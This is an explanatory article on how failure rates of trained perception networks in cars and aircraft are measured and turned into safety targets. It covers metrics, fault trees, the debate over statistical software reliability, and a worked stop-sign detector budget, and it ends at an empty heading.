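# Measuring how often a trained neural network fails and deriving safety measures from the results

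## What counts as a failure of a trained network and how it is measured

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, often millions. It takes the pixels of a camera image and computes an output, such as boxes around the pedestrians in the picture. To train it, people mark the right answers, called labels, on a large collection of example images. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters step by step until the outputs come close to the labels, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows. Developers of automated cars, trains and aircraft want such networks because they recognise people and signs much better than hand-written programs do.

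No trained network is right every time. Safety engineers have long dealt with parts that fail by working out how often a part may fail before the whole system becomes too dangerous, measuring how often it does fail, and adding protection where the rate is too high. The first difficulty in applying this method to a network is deciding what counts as a failure.

### Training data, test data and the operating domain

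Developers set aside some of their labelled images as test data and never train the network on them. A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones, so only the test images give a fair estimate of how it will do in service. The two sets have to be separate. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) warn of leakage between them in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a catalogue of problems compiled at the car supplier Bosch. Nearly identical frames from one video may land in both sets, and developers who repeatedly test new versions on the same images gradually tune the network to those images. Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, keeps its sets separate by assigning each city to only one.

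Test images should also resemble the images the system will process in use. The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and light. The operational profile is how often each condition occurs in real use. Two cities can have the same operating domain but very different profiles if one has five foggy days a year and the other has fifty.

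### From a weakness to a hazard

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) describes how a weakness in a deep neural network (DNN) for highly automated driving (HAD) can lead to harm. The network has an insufficiency, a lasting weakness that stays hidden until a triggering input exposes it and the network gives a wrong output. Whether the wrong output causes harm depends on the rest of the system and on the situation.

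Poor detection of partly hidden people is a well-measured insufficiency. On street images from the KITTI collection, *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of largely hidden pedestrians and 3% of fully visible ones. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors perform worst when something, such as a parked car, hides the lower body. If a detector misses a man standing behind a parked car, the image of him is the triggering input and the missing box around him is the wrong output. The miss does no harm if he stays on the pavement, but if he steps into the road and no other sensor detects him, the car using the detector keeps going. Abrecht and colleagues describe a wrong output that is harmless by luck, in which a network mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for a different sign that also orders the car to stop.

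Authors use "error" and "failure" differently. In the classic vocabulary of Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a fault causes an error inside the system, and a failure occurs only when the system's service deviates from correct service. Many errors never cause a failure. Sämann and colleagues follow this usage. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), which is about aircraft, treats every incorrect response of the network as a failure. Abrecht and colleagues take their terms from ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard on systems that can be dangerous even when nothing has malfunctioned.

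| Link in the chain | Term used here | Sämann and colleagues | Abrecht and colleagues | Pai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting weakness of the network | insufficiency | DNN insufficiency | functional insufficiency | insufficient generalisation |
| Input that exposes it | triggering input | triggering event | triggering condition | no special term |
| Wrong output | network failure | error | output insufficiency | failure |
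| Dangerous state or behaviour of the whole system | hazard | failure | hazardous behaviour | failure condition |

From here on, *network failure* means an output of the trained network that is wrong in a way that matters for safety, and *hazard* means a state of the whole system that can lead to harm. A bounding box two pixels too far left is wrong, but it is not a network failure.

### Counting hits and misses

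A pedestrian detector gives each of its boxes a confidence score, and the evaluation discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. It then compares the remaining boxes with the labels. A true positive (TP) is a pedestrian with a matching box. A false negative (FN) is a pedestrian without one, in plain words a miss. A false positive (FP) is a box with no pedestrian to match it, or a second box on a pedestrian who already has one. Other classification tasks also count true negatives, but an image has practically endless places where a box could be and rightly is not, so that count is useless here. Gharib and Bondavalli, in *On the Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning Algorithms for Safety-critical Systems*, give the usual ratios:

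recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

If 100 pedestrians appear in the test images and the detector finds 92 of them while drawing 23 false boxes, its recall is 92% and its precision is 92/115, or 80%. The miss rate is 1 minus recall, here 8%. A miss can kill someone, while a false positive makes the car brake unnecessarily, which is less serious but can also cause an accident. Gharib and Bondavalli point out that moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate.

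A detected box matches a pedestrian if it overlaps the labelled box enough. Intersection over union measures this overlap as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) counts a hit when the value is above 0.5. For example, if both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detected box is shifted 10 pixels sideways, they share 3,000 of the 5,000 pixels they cover, which gives 0.6 and a hit. At a shift of 14 pixels, they share 2,600 of 5,400, which gives 0.48. The detection then adds one false negative and one false positive to the count, although a car would probably brake for it either way.

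Other matching rules have the same problem near their thresholds. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) match a detection to a car or truck when the two centres are within 2 metres of each other. A vehicle placed 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, though they concede that real driving software could cope with the error. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without its matching rule.

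### Near and distant pedestrians

Recall gives every miss the same weight, and physics does not. For a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the braking formula of Kaul and colleagues reduces to

a = v² / (2 (R − v·t))

where a is the constant deceleration needed to stop in time, v the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) and with their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an obstacle 50 metres away calls for 0.7 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. At 10 metres it calls for 4.6 m/s², which falls in the band that Kaul and colleagues label critical. The car also has many more images in which to find the obstacle that is 50 metres away.

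Feifel and colleagues used a similar calculation to decide which pedestrians count as near. They added the braking distance at 30 km/h on a slippery road, the distance travelled during 0.4 seconds of processing and some fixed margins to get 22 metres. Their test set, from the CityPersons collection, held 348 clearly visible pedestrians nearer than that and 1,269 farther away. An overall miss rate doesn't show how many of the missed pedestrians were near. It would be 2.2% whether a detector missed 35 near pedestrians and no distant ones, or 35 distant pedestrians and no near ones.

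The effect also appears in real detectors. Feifel and colleagues trained 44 of them, 11 on each of four network designs, and scored them by miss rates averaged over several thresholds. The design FPN-ResNet-50 came last on the usual benchmark, with 11.6%, but second on near pedestrians alone, with 4.5%, though the ranges for the middle places overlap so much that their order could be due to chance. The same design won both times. With a low enough threshold, 37 of the 44 detectors could find all 348 near pedestrians. But at the highest threshold that kept misses of near pedestrians to a minimum, every detector drew at least 0.48 boxes per image that had nothing to do with any pedestrian.

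False positives have the same problem. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) observes that mean average precision, a common score that combines precision and recall over many thresholds, is roughly the same whether a detector reports a nonexistent object directly in front of the car or 30 metres behind it.

Researchers have proposed safety-weighted metrics. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) weights each object by its distance from the car, how close the two will come and how soon. The weight is a reward if the object is detected and a penalty if it is missed. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) applies such weights to recall. Suppose a detector finds nine pedestrians on distant pavements, each with a weight of 0.1, but misses one in the car's path with a weight of 0.9. Plain recall is 90%,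 but weighted recall is 0.9 out of 1.8, or 50%. *EPSM* (2025) also accounts for how severe a collision with each type of object would be.

Many of the weights given to errors depend on time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, but *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that this can be infinite for an object that is nevertheless critical. For example, a child walking along the kerb is not on a collision course until she turns. Kaul and colleagues instead rank missed vehicles by the hardest braking each would have required. Of 3,237 misses that would have required more than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above 4 seconds. Across two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of all errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Even the remaining count is too high because their filter ignores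 lanes, so about 90% of the "critical" missed cars in one dataset were not in the test car's path. They recommend using their scores to find misses worth studying, not to certify a vehicle.

### The probability of failure

A trained network that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same input. It is either always right on a given image or always wrong, so it does not fail at random as a worn relay does. Chance enters through the world, which decides which images arrive. Pai accordingly defines the probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs x:

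P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

The network's probability of failure is the sum of P(x) × 1(x) over all inputs, where P(x) is the probability that input x occurs and 1(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on x and 0 if it is right. Some safety engineers reject any such number for software. In an invented example with three kinds of encounter, each kind adds to the sum its share of all encounters multiplied by the fraction of that kind on which the network is wrong.

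| Kind of encounter with a pedestrian | Share of all encounters | Fraction on which the network is wrong | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.0080 |
| Night | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.0072 |
| Fog | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0060 |
| All | 1.00 | | 0.0212 |

The network fails in 2.1% of encounters. Fog makes up 2% of the encounters and 28% of the failures. In a town where fog accounts for 10% of encounters and daylight for 72%, the same network fails in 4.4%. On a test set with equal numbers of all three kinds of encounter, it would fail in 11.7%. These rates differ only because the operational profile differs. Since nobody knows the true profile exactly, a failure rate from test data is always an estimate.

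### Per image, per encounter and per hour

The unit chosen for a failure rate can change the number by a factor of thousands. Pai works through the example of a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety analysis tolerates at most 1 malfunction of the alert in 1,000 flight hours. The component that contains the network may therefore overlook a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. During each approach, the network processes 12 images, and the component reports a sign if at least 6 of them yield a detection, so it overlooks the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more images.

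If the misses are independent of one another, the binomial formula gives the chance of that:

P(overlooked) = Σ (12 choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where p is the miss rate per image. The limit holds as long as p stays below about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten then overlooks it in only about 5 of 100,000 approaches. With the two signs per four-hour flight that Pai assumes, that comes to 2.5 overlooked signs in 100,000 flight hours. All three figures describe one network.

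Converting a failure rate per image into a rate per encounter depends heavily on whether the failures are independent, and successive images of the same sign are very alike. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case where the network misses either all 12 images or none, the rate per approach is 1 in 10 rather than 5 in 100,000.

### Tracing failures to hazards

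The limit of 1 in 1,000 flight hours in Pai's example comes from a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the dangerous states a system can get into, judge how severe the consequences of each would be, and set stricter requirements for the worse ones. Hazard analysis covers the whole aircraft or vehicle, so *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), guidance on AI in cars from the International Organization for Standardization, leaves it out of scope.

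A fault tree has a hazard at the top and the component failures that can cause it branching out below. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and for rare events their probabilities roughly add up. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Suppose a car fails to brake for a pedestrian if its camera network misses her (1 encounter in 1,000) and its radar does too (1 in 100), or if the brakes are defective (1 in a million). The probability that both sensors miss her is then 1 in 100,000, and the probability that the car fails to brake is 1.1 in 100,000. Engineers also work down the tree to divide a limit for the hazard among the components. Pai enters the network's failures in the tree as an event with a probability, and acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice in aviation, where fault trees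 leave out software errors.

Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction to a fault tree. Engineers take one component at a time, list the ways it can fail, and trace how each failure affects the system and how severe that effect is. For a detector, Sämann and colleagues list most of these failures: missed objects, detections of objects that aren't there, wrong sizes or positions, unreliable confidence scores, and late answers. The method can reveal hazards that nobody had thought to put at the top of a fault tree.

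### Measuring, comparing and measuring again

Engineers can compare the measured failure rate with its limit, make a change, and measure again. Suppose tests show that the sign detector misses 15% of images, when the limit is 10%. If the misses are independent, the component would then overlook 6.7 signs in 10,000, more than three times its limit. The engineers could retrain the network with more images of the kind it misses. They could also keep the network unchanged and have the component report a sign after 5 detections out of 12, which would lower the rate to 0.7 in 10,000. This looser rule allows more false alarms, so engineers need to measure those against a separate limit. In the pedestrian example, keeping the car off the road in fog would lower the failure rate from 2.1% of all encounters to 1.6% of those that remain.

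*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) applied this loop to a real detector. It responded to dangerous misses in driving sequences by changing the training procedure to give pedestrians at risk more weight, then measured again. Misses in the critical zone fell, and overall detection held up. Measuring again matters because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere. Abrecht and colleagues caution that extra data for rare cases may affect performance on others, so a network that has improved in fog may have become worse at night.

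## The view that learned software should have no failure rate

Engineers count the failures of hardware such as relays and brake valves, compare the count with a limit, and count again after a change. Many safety engineers hold that software, which includes trained networks, needs different treatment. Their view is older than deep learning and is based on the different ways hardware and software fail.

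### Worn parts and design faults

A relay fails when its contacts corrode or its spring breaks. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but thousands like it have failed before, so an engineer can look up their failure rate and enter it in a fault tree. Daniels and Tudor (2022) point out in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software does not corrode, fatigue or vary in manufacture. Given the same input and internal state, a program always produces the same output. If that output is wrong, someone made a mistake in the design, and the mistake stays until someone finds and corrects it. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to random. On this view, a program is either right or wrong, and a failure rate only distracts from finding what is wrong with it.

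Statisticians who do calculate failure rates for software often assume that every run has the same probability of success, like tosses of a biased coin. Daniels and Tudor attack this assumption. In one of their examples, a program gives a wrong answer when its counter goes back to zero after 65,535. A tester who has watched 65,535 correct runs will feel most confident just before the failure. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If someone starts it on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Daniels and Tudor also cite the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, in which a small change in the operational profile from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software's behaviour.

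### Standards that prescribe methods

Aircraft developers follow DO-178C, a set of guidelines for airborne software. They give each piece of software a level based on how bad the consequences of its failure would be. The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the software, but it implies no failure rate. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) quotes the guidelines' statement that the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". Aircraft hardware gets both a level and a numerical limit.

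MIL-STD-882E, the system safety standard of the US Department of Defense, contains a similar warning, also quoted by Lohn, that engineers can hardly determine how likely one software function is to fail and cannot use past data to do it. One reason, given in a longer extract on the website of LDRA, a vendor of software testing tools, is that software is generally specific to its application. An engineer can apply the history of one relay to others of the same type, but can learn little about a flight computer's program from the history of a different program.

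ISO 26262 is the main standard for malfunctions of electronic systems in cars. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S1 to S3), exposure, or how often the situation arises (E1 to E4), and controllability, or how hard it is for the driver to prevent harm (C1 to C3). A table converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which depends only on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the most demanding level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower sums get the label QM, for quality management, and require only the company's normal quality process. An airbag that inflates for no reason is a typical ASIL D hazard, and the loss of both rear lights is ASIL A.

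The ASIL then determines the methods. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples from the software part of the standard: code inspections and measurements of how much of the code the tests have executed. Developers of ASIL D software must apply the most rigorous practices, but they do not have to show that the software fails fewer than a certain number of times per hour.

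IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, gives statistics a larger role. It recommends probabilistic testing, and an annex lists how many hours without failure would support each integrity level. Even so, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find it odd that a safety function carried out by software has a reliability requirement, yet nobody has to demonstrate that the software meets its part of it. Developers use the recommended methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated the reliability to assessors, and they think it should be routine.

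### What a number might conceal

Daniels and Tudor wrote when companies were lobbying to use off-the-shelf software in safety-critical systems because it had a long service record. They fear "exaggerated confidence" in such records. Their opponents Ladkin and Littlewood share this concern. They heard from assessors about developers who want to take the operating hours from their logs, consult the annex and declare their software fit for a high integrity level. They warn that this generally won't work, because the conditions that the mathematics requires do not hold.

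The absence of known faults can also mislead when it results from repairs. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault corrected. Neither has a known fault at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect the second to fail again in new ways. A network retrained on every pedestrian it missed is like the second program. Even if it now detects all of them, that is weak evidence that it will detect new pedestrians.

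People who hold the traditional view also worry that developers who have met a numerical target will stop looking for faults. This worry has some force when the target is lenient. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) favours numerical targets but describes such a case. Suppose a new warning light guards against a risk so low that people have always accepted it. A light that often fails to come on is still better than none, so the target can be very lenient, and developers could meet it while leaving faults they could easily have removed. The paper therefore requires two separate arguments, one that the component meets its target and another that the developers removed faults as far as was reasonably practicable.

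The best evidence for prescribing methods is the record of aircraft software. Daniels and Tudor count nearly 30 years of service under DO-178C and its predecessor, with 27,012 commercial jets flying when they wrote. They know of no accident in passenger service that destroyed an aircraft because such software failed to implement its requirements. In the accidents where software played a part, it met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the software was following its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a sensor failed.

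Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, agree that the record is extraordinary. But they point out that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, but omits the calculation. It also relies on evidence gathered after the aircraft entered service. To apply the argument to the next aircraft, someone would have to show that earlier systems met their limits and that the prescribed methods were the reason.

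For a trained network, the record is even weaker evidence, because it comes from code that people wrote to meet explicit requirements. Borg and colleagues conclude that code reviews and exhaustive coverage testing do not apply to deep networks. Nobody can read a network's millions of parameters and see that it mishandles fog, the way a reviewer can read a line of code and see that it mishandles leap years. Coverage testing reveals little because a typical image network carries out nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so one test image executes most of the code. An engineer who rejects failure rates therefore has little other evidence to offer for a network.

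### Fixed software and random inputs

Kläs and colleagues accept that a network fails systematically, but they still want to estimate how often it fails. Standards already set numerical targets for whole safety functions, such as collision avoidance. Any fault that remains in the software adds to the function's failure rate, whether or not anyone has estimated by how much. Kläs and colleagues propose to forecast how likely the remaining faults are to become active in use. They argue that this makes particular sense for learned components, because faults very probably remain in them and good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will matter. Borg and colleagues make the stronger claim that deep networks will inevitably fail on some new inputs.

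Pai's formula for the probability of failure rests on the same reasoning, since its only random element is the input. Ladkin and Littlewood had already made this argument for ordinary programs. They write correctness as a function of the input alone, which is what "systematic" means, and the probability comes entirely from how often each input occurs.

Tudor had debated the point with Littlewood on a mailing list for safety engineers. He granted that the environment is almost certainly random, but insisted that the software is not random and therefore has no reliability. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, offered to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair" instead. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, makes a similar point with the example of a healthy man of 60 about to take two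 steps forward. His chance of dying is tiny if he is facing his lawn and close to certain if he is standing on the parapet of a 50-storey building, so the question has a reasonable answer only once someone says where he is standing. The dispute so far is mostly about terminology.

The counter example is also less of a problem for networks than for many other programs, because it depends on memory, with each run changing the state in which the next one starts. Pai notes that a network of the kind in his sign detector keeps no memory from one image to the next, and Daniels and Tudor themselves concede that a constant probability might be a fair assumption for software without memory. The software around a network often does have memory, for example to follow a pedestrian from image to image. Ladkin and Littlewood deal with this by treating everything that arrives between two resets as a single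 input. For the sign detector, a whole approach to a sign would then count as one trial, provided that the component resets before each sign.

### When the inputs change

The leap-year example is harder to dismiss. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake, since anyone testing software that depends on the date should sample all the dates on which it will run. That works for calendars because the dates are known in advance, but nobody can list the street scenes of the next four years. A network may likewise fail on an input that its developers did not know to test, such as a new design of road sign.

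Ladkin and Littlewood require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to the recorded one, "not merely similar". Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded history but occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two sets of inputs differ only in that respect. They also report a case in which developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Developers of a neural network know even less about which features of its inputs it depends on.

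How much this matters varies with the application. The emergency shutdown software for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated this with high confidence. Demands on such a system are rare, and Ladkin adds that the nuclear industry believes it understands the system's environment very well after decades of study. A pedestrian detector in city traffic has neither advantage. Pai concedes that a network's miss rate may change over the long run as its inputs drift, and treats the rate as constant only while their distribution stays stable.

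Kläs and colleagues try to include this ignorance in the calculation. Their example is a detector for stop signs on public streets in Germany, which may overlook a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases. Sooner or later it will process images from outside that domain, because the car crosses into France or because Germany redesigns the sign. Nobody can test all such images representatively, so they assume that the detector fails on every one of them. If q is the share of outside images and p the failure rate on the rest, then

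p · (1 − q) + q ≤ 0.002

With q at 0.0005, p may be at most 0.0015, so q takes up a quarter of the allowance before testing begins. Kläs and colleagues expect q to grow over time as streets and signs change. If it reached 0.002, even a detector that never failed in Germany would only just meet the target. Allowing for q is a better response to the leap-year problem than ignoring it, but the result depends on how accurate the value of q is. They acknowledge that statistics alone can rarely supply that value and that experts usually have to estimate it pessimistically.

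### Components without an integrity level

Under ISO 26262, a component rated QM gets no special safety work. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (February 2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm argue that this is a mistake for AI components. They show how such a component can create a hazard by performing inadequately, even though nothing in it has malfunctioned.

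In their example, a car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A perception component decides whether the car is on one. On a similar road close to a motorway, the component wrongly places the car on the motorway, and the system offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle. Abbaspour and colleagues rate this S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, so the component is QM, and they add that the driver is responsible for switching the feature on only where it is safe. They then assess the same event under ISO 21448, which requires an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero. The ratings are still S2 and C2, so the component now needs further work. They also doubt that the driver is much of a safeguard here, since drivers may not know the exact conditions in which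 the feature is safe.

The example is hypothetical, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the risk is too high without measuring it. It still shows that a low integrity level is not evidence of good performance. Their proposed remedy includes numerical targets. The component should judge correctly whether the car is on a suitable road at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false judgement in ten hours of continuous operation. Their example of a target for the whole system is one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false judgement in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the driver and the other safeguards would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 false judgements from leading to such an event.

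## The view that a network should be tested against a numerical limit

Abbaspour and colleagues propose numerical targets but do not explain how developers could show that a network meets one. Michael Kläs, Lisa Jöckel, Rasmus Adler and Jan Reich at Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute for software engineering, have worked out a detailed argument for showing this, which they present as an assurance case. Its top claim is that the network component is sufficiently safe, and they split this into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

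*An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) divides the safety argument into two branches, one about effort and one about the target, and assigns each stage of development to one or both. Building the network and looking for its weak points count only towards the branch about effort, while testing on fresh images counts only towards the branch about the target.

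### As low as reasonably practicable

The rule that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) comes from British law. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a safety measure only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives its inspectors two examples in *ALARP "at a glance"*. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

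Under ALARP, a safety measure can be compulsory even when its cost exceeds its benefit, which would rule it out in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The larger the original risk, the larger this excess may be. ALARP does not make every measure compulsory, and HSE reminds its inspectors that accidents will sometimes happen even where a risk is ALARP.

Inspectors usually judge an employer's precautions by comparing them with recognised good practice. When a new technology has no such practice, someone has to weigh each further measure from first principles. Developers of neural networks are mostly in this position. Kläs and colleagues suggest that developers track what each measure achieves and stop when further measures bring little improvement. For example, developers who try random training settings should continue as long as the network keeps improving by a reasonable amount. Kläs and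 colleagues admit that critics could attack this part of their argument because too little is known about which measures work.

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) weigh risk against cost, both in pounds, for a network that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. An inspector costs £350 per image. On 246 test images, the network passed 7 of 45 porous welds and 2 of 64 cracked ones as sound. The paper compares three procedures: an inspector checks every image, the network decides alone, or an inspector rechecks only the images in which the network reports a serious defect. The third procedure would be best once more than 82.4% of the welds were sound if porosity were the only defect, or more than 87.2% if cracking were. The researchers choose the procedure with the lowest expected cost, which is the ordinary cost-benefit rule, without the extra weight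 that British law puts on safety.

### Why effort needs a target beside it

A traffic sign recogniser may be as good as is reasonably practicable and still get one stop sign in 200 wrong. Kläs and colleagues use this example to show why effort alone cannot justify putting a network in a car, which might then regularly ignore other drivers' right of way. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the same gap in a British defence standard that relies on ALARP, since there may be no practicable way to make the risk of a new technology acceptable. A fixed target prevents developers from using the component in that situation. The branch about effort covers the opposite case, where the target is too lenient, like the one for the new warning light.

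*Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) notes that Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the remaining risk is "judged acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not set a numerical limit for this judgement.

Adler, with Wolny, Vock and colleagues, gives another reason for working with numbers in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (2025). In AMLAS, a popular method for building safety arguments about machine learning, developers break a claim of sufficient safety down into smaller claims, such as that the training data is good enough and that the network is sufficiently correct. How good the data must be depends on how good the network is, so developers can't settle one of these claims without the others. Developers can instead divide a numerical target into known shares, one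 for each source of failure. Wolny and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on when to use each structure.

### The stop-sign budget

The worked example is again the detector for German stop signs, with its target of at most 0.002 misses without warning per image of a sign. If the detector gives a warning, the car can slow down or ask the driver to take over. Kläs and colleagues require 99.99% confidence that the detector meets the target, so a detector with a true rate above 0.002 would have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the test.

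They take the 0.002 as given. It is easy to make mistakes when deriving such a target, and *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds some in the example in ISO 21448. The figure is also lenient. If each encounter consisted of one image, a car that passes ten stop signs a day would miss one without warning about every 50 days, and the car's other systems would have to prevent most of those misses from causing harm.

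Suppose the developers test the detector on 100,000 new images of stop signs. A miss rate of 0.002 means 200 misses on average, but a detector with a slightly higher rate could miss only 190 by luck. To rule out luck with 99.99% confidence, the detector must miss fewer than 149.

This calculation assumes that the car never leaves the conditions in which the developers tested the detector. If images from outside that scope make up a share q of 0.0005, the earlier condition p · (1 − q) + q ≤ 0.002 lowers the limit for p, the miss rate inside the scope, to about 0.0015. The detector may then miss only about 105 of the 100,000 test signs. (Kläs and colleagues go on to simplify the left side into an expression that appears to be a mistake, since it comes to nearly 1 for these values.)

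A runtime monitor can win back some of the allowance. It might flag images taken in bad weather, for instance, because misses are more likely there. Suppose it flags 85 of 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but with so few cases the developers can claim only about 30% at the required confidence. If d is this proven share, the condition becomes

p · (1 − q − d) + q ≤ 0.002

and the limit for p rises to 0.0015 / 0.6995, or about 0.0021. The numbers in the example do not quite fit together, though. A detector with 200 misses in 100,000 images would fail the test even with this help. A detector good enough to pass would leave the developers fewer misses on which to test the monitor, so they could prove a smaller share.

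The car can also check whether it is still in Germany. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of the outside images arise because the car has left the country and that satellite positioning detects this 99% of the time. The check then catches a share g = 0.495 of all outside images, which raises the limit for p to 0.0025. They also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar inputs, but leave them out of the calculation. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on German streets, but they have no representative sample of outside images for measuring how many it catches.

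### Wrong labels in the test data

So far the calculation has assumed that every label is correct. But if a labeller overlooks a stop sign behind a branch, the image isn't tested as a stop-sign image, and nobody counts the miss if the detector overlooks the sign too. Kläs and colleagues expect people and networks to struggle with many of the same images, so they assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss. If the share of wrong labels, w, is 0.001, these hidden misses account for half of the target. With no other terms in the calculation, the number of misses allowed falls from 149 to 64.

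They made a slip when they combined wrong labels with the monitor. They subtracted w from the finished limit, 0.0021 − 0.001, and got 0.0011. This credits the monitor with flagging 30% of the concealed misses, although the developers could test it only on misses they knew about. The formula that Kläs and colleagues later printed on a conference poster contains all the terms and gives no such credit:

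p · (1 − q − d) + q · (1 − g) + w · (1 − q) ≤ 0.002

Without the location check, the limit for p is only about 0.0007. Each row of the table adds one term to those in the row above.

| Term added | Limit for p | Misses allowed in 100,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| None, testing alone | 0.0020 | fewer than 149 |
| Use outside the scope, q = 0.0005 | 0.0015 | about 105 |
| Warnings from the monitor, d = 0.30 | 0.0021 | about 160 |
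| Location check, g = 0.495 | 0.0025 | about 190 |
| Wrong labels, w = 0.001 | 0.0011 | about 70 |

### What developers gain from a budget

A test can give clearer evidence against a numerical claim than against a claim that the developers followed good practice. If the detector missed more than about 255 of the 100,000 signs, the developers would know, with the same 99.99% confidence, that its miss rate is above 0.002. If it missed between 149 and 255, the test would be inconclusive and they would need more images.

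The budget also lets developers compare different measures. In earlier arguments about numerical targets, developers relied on the failure rate from testing and discussed everything else in words, if at all, so they could not calculate the benefit of a location check. In this example, the check raises the final limit from 0.0007 to 0.0011. Halving the number of wrong labels would raise it further, to 0.0018, so the developers should work on labels for the next month. The formula does not account for false alarms. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every miss, but the car would hardly be able to drive, so developers need a separate limit for them.

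Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a historical example for each side of the wider dispute about using numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, engineers were seriously worried about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on calculated risks that were far too low. According to *CUBICS* (2026), safety cases in industry usually give statistical evidence for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

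### How good are the labels?

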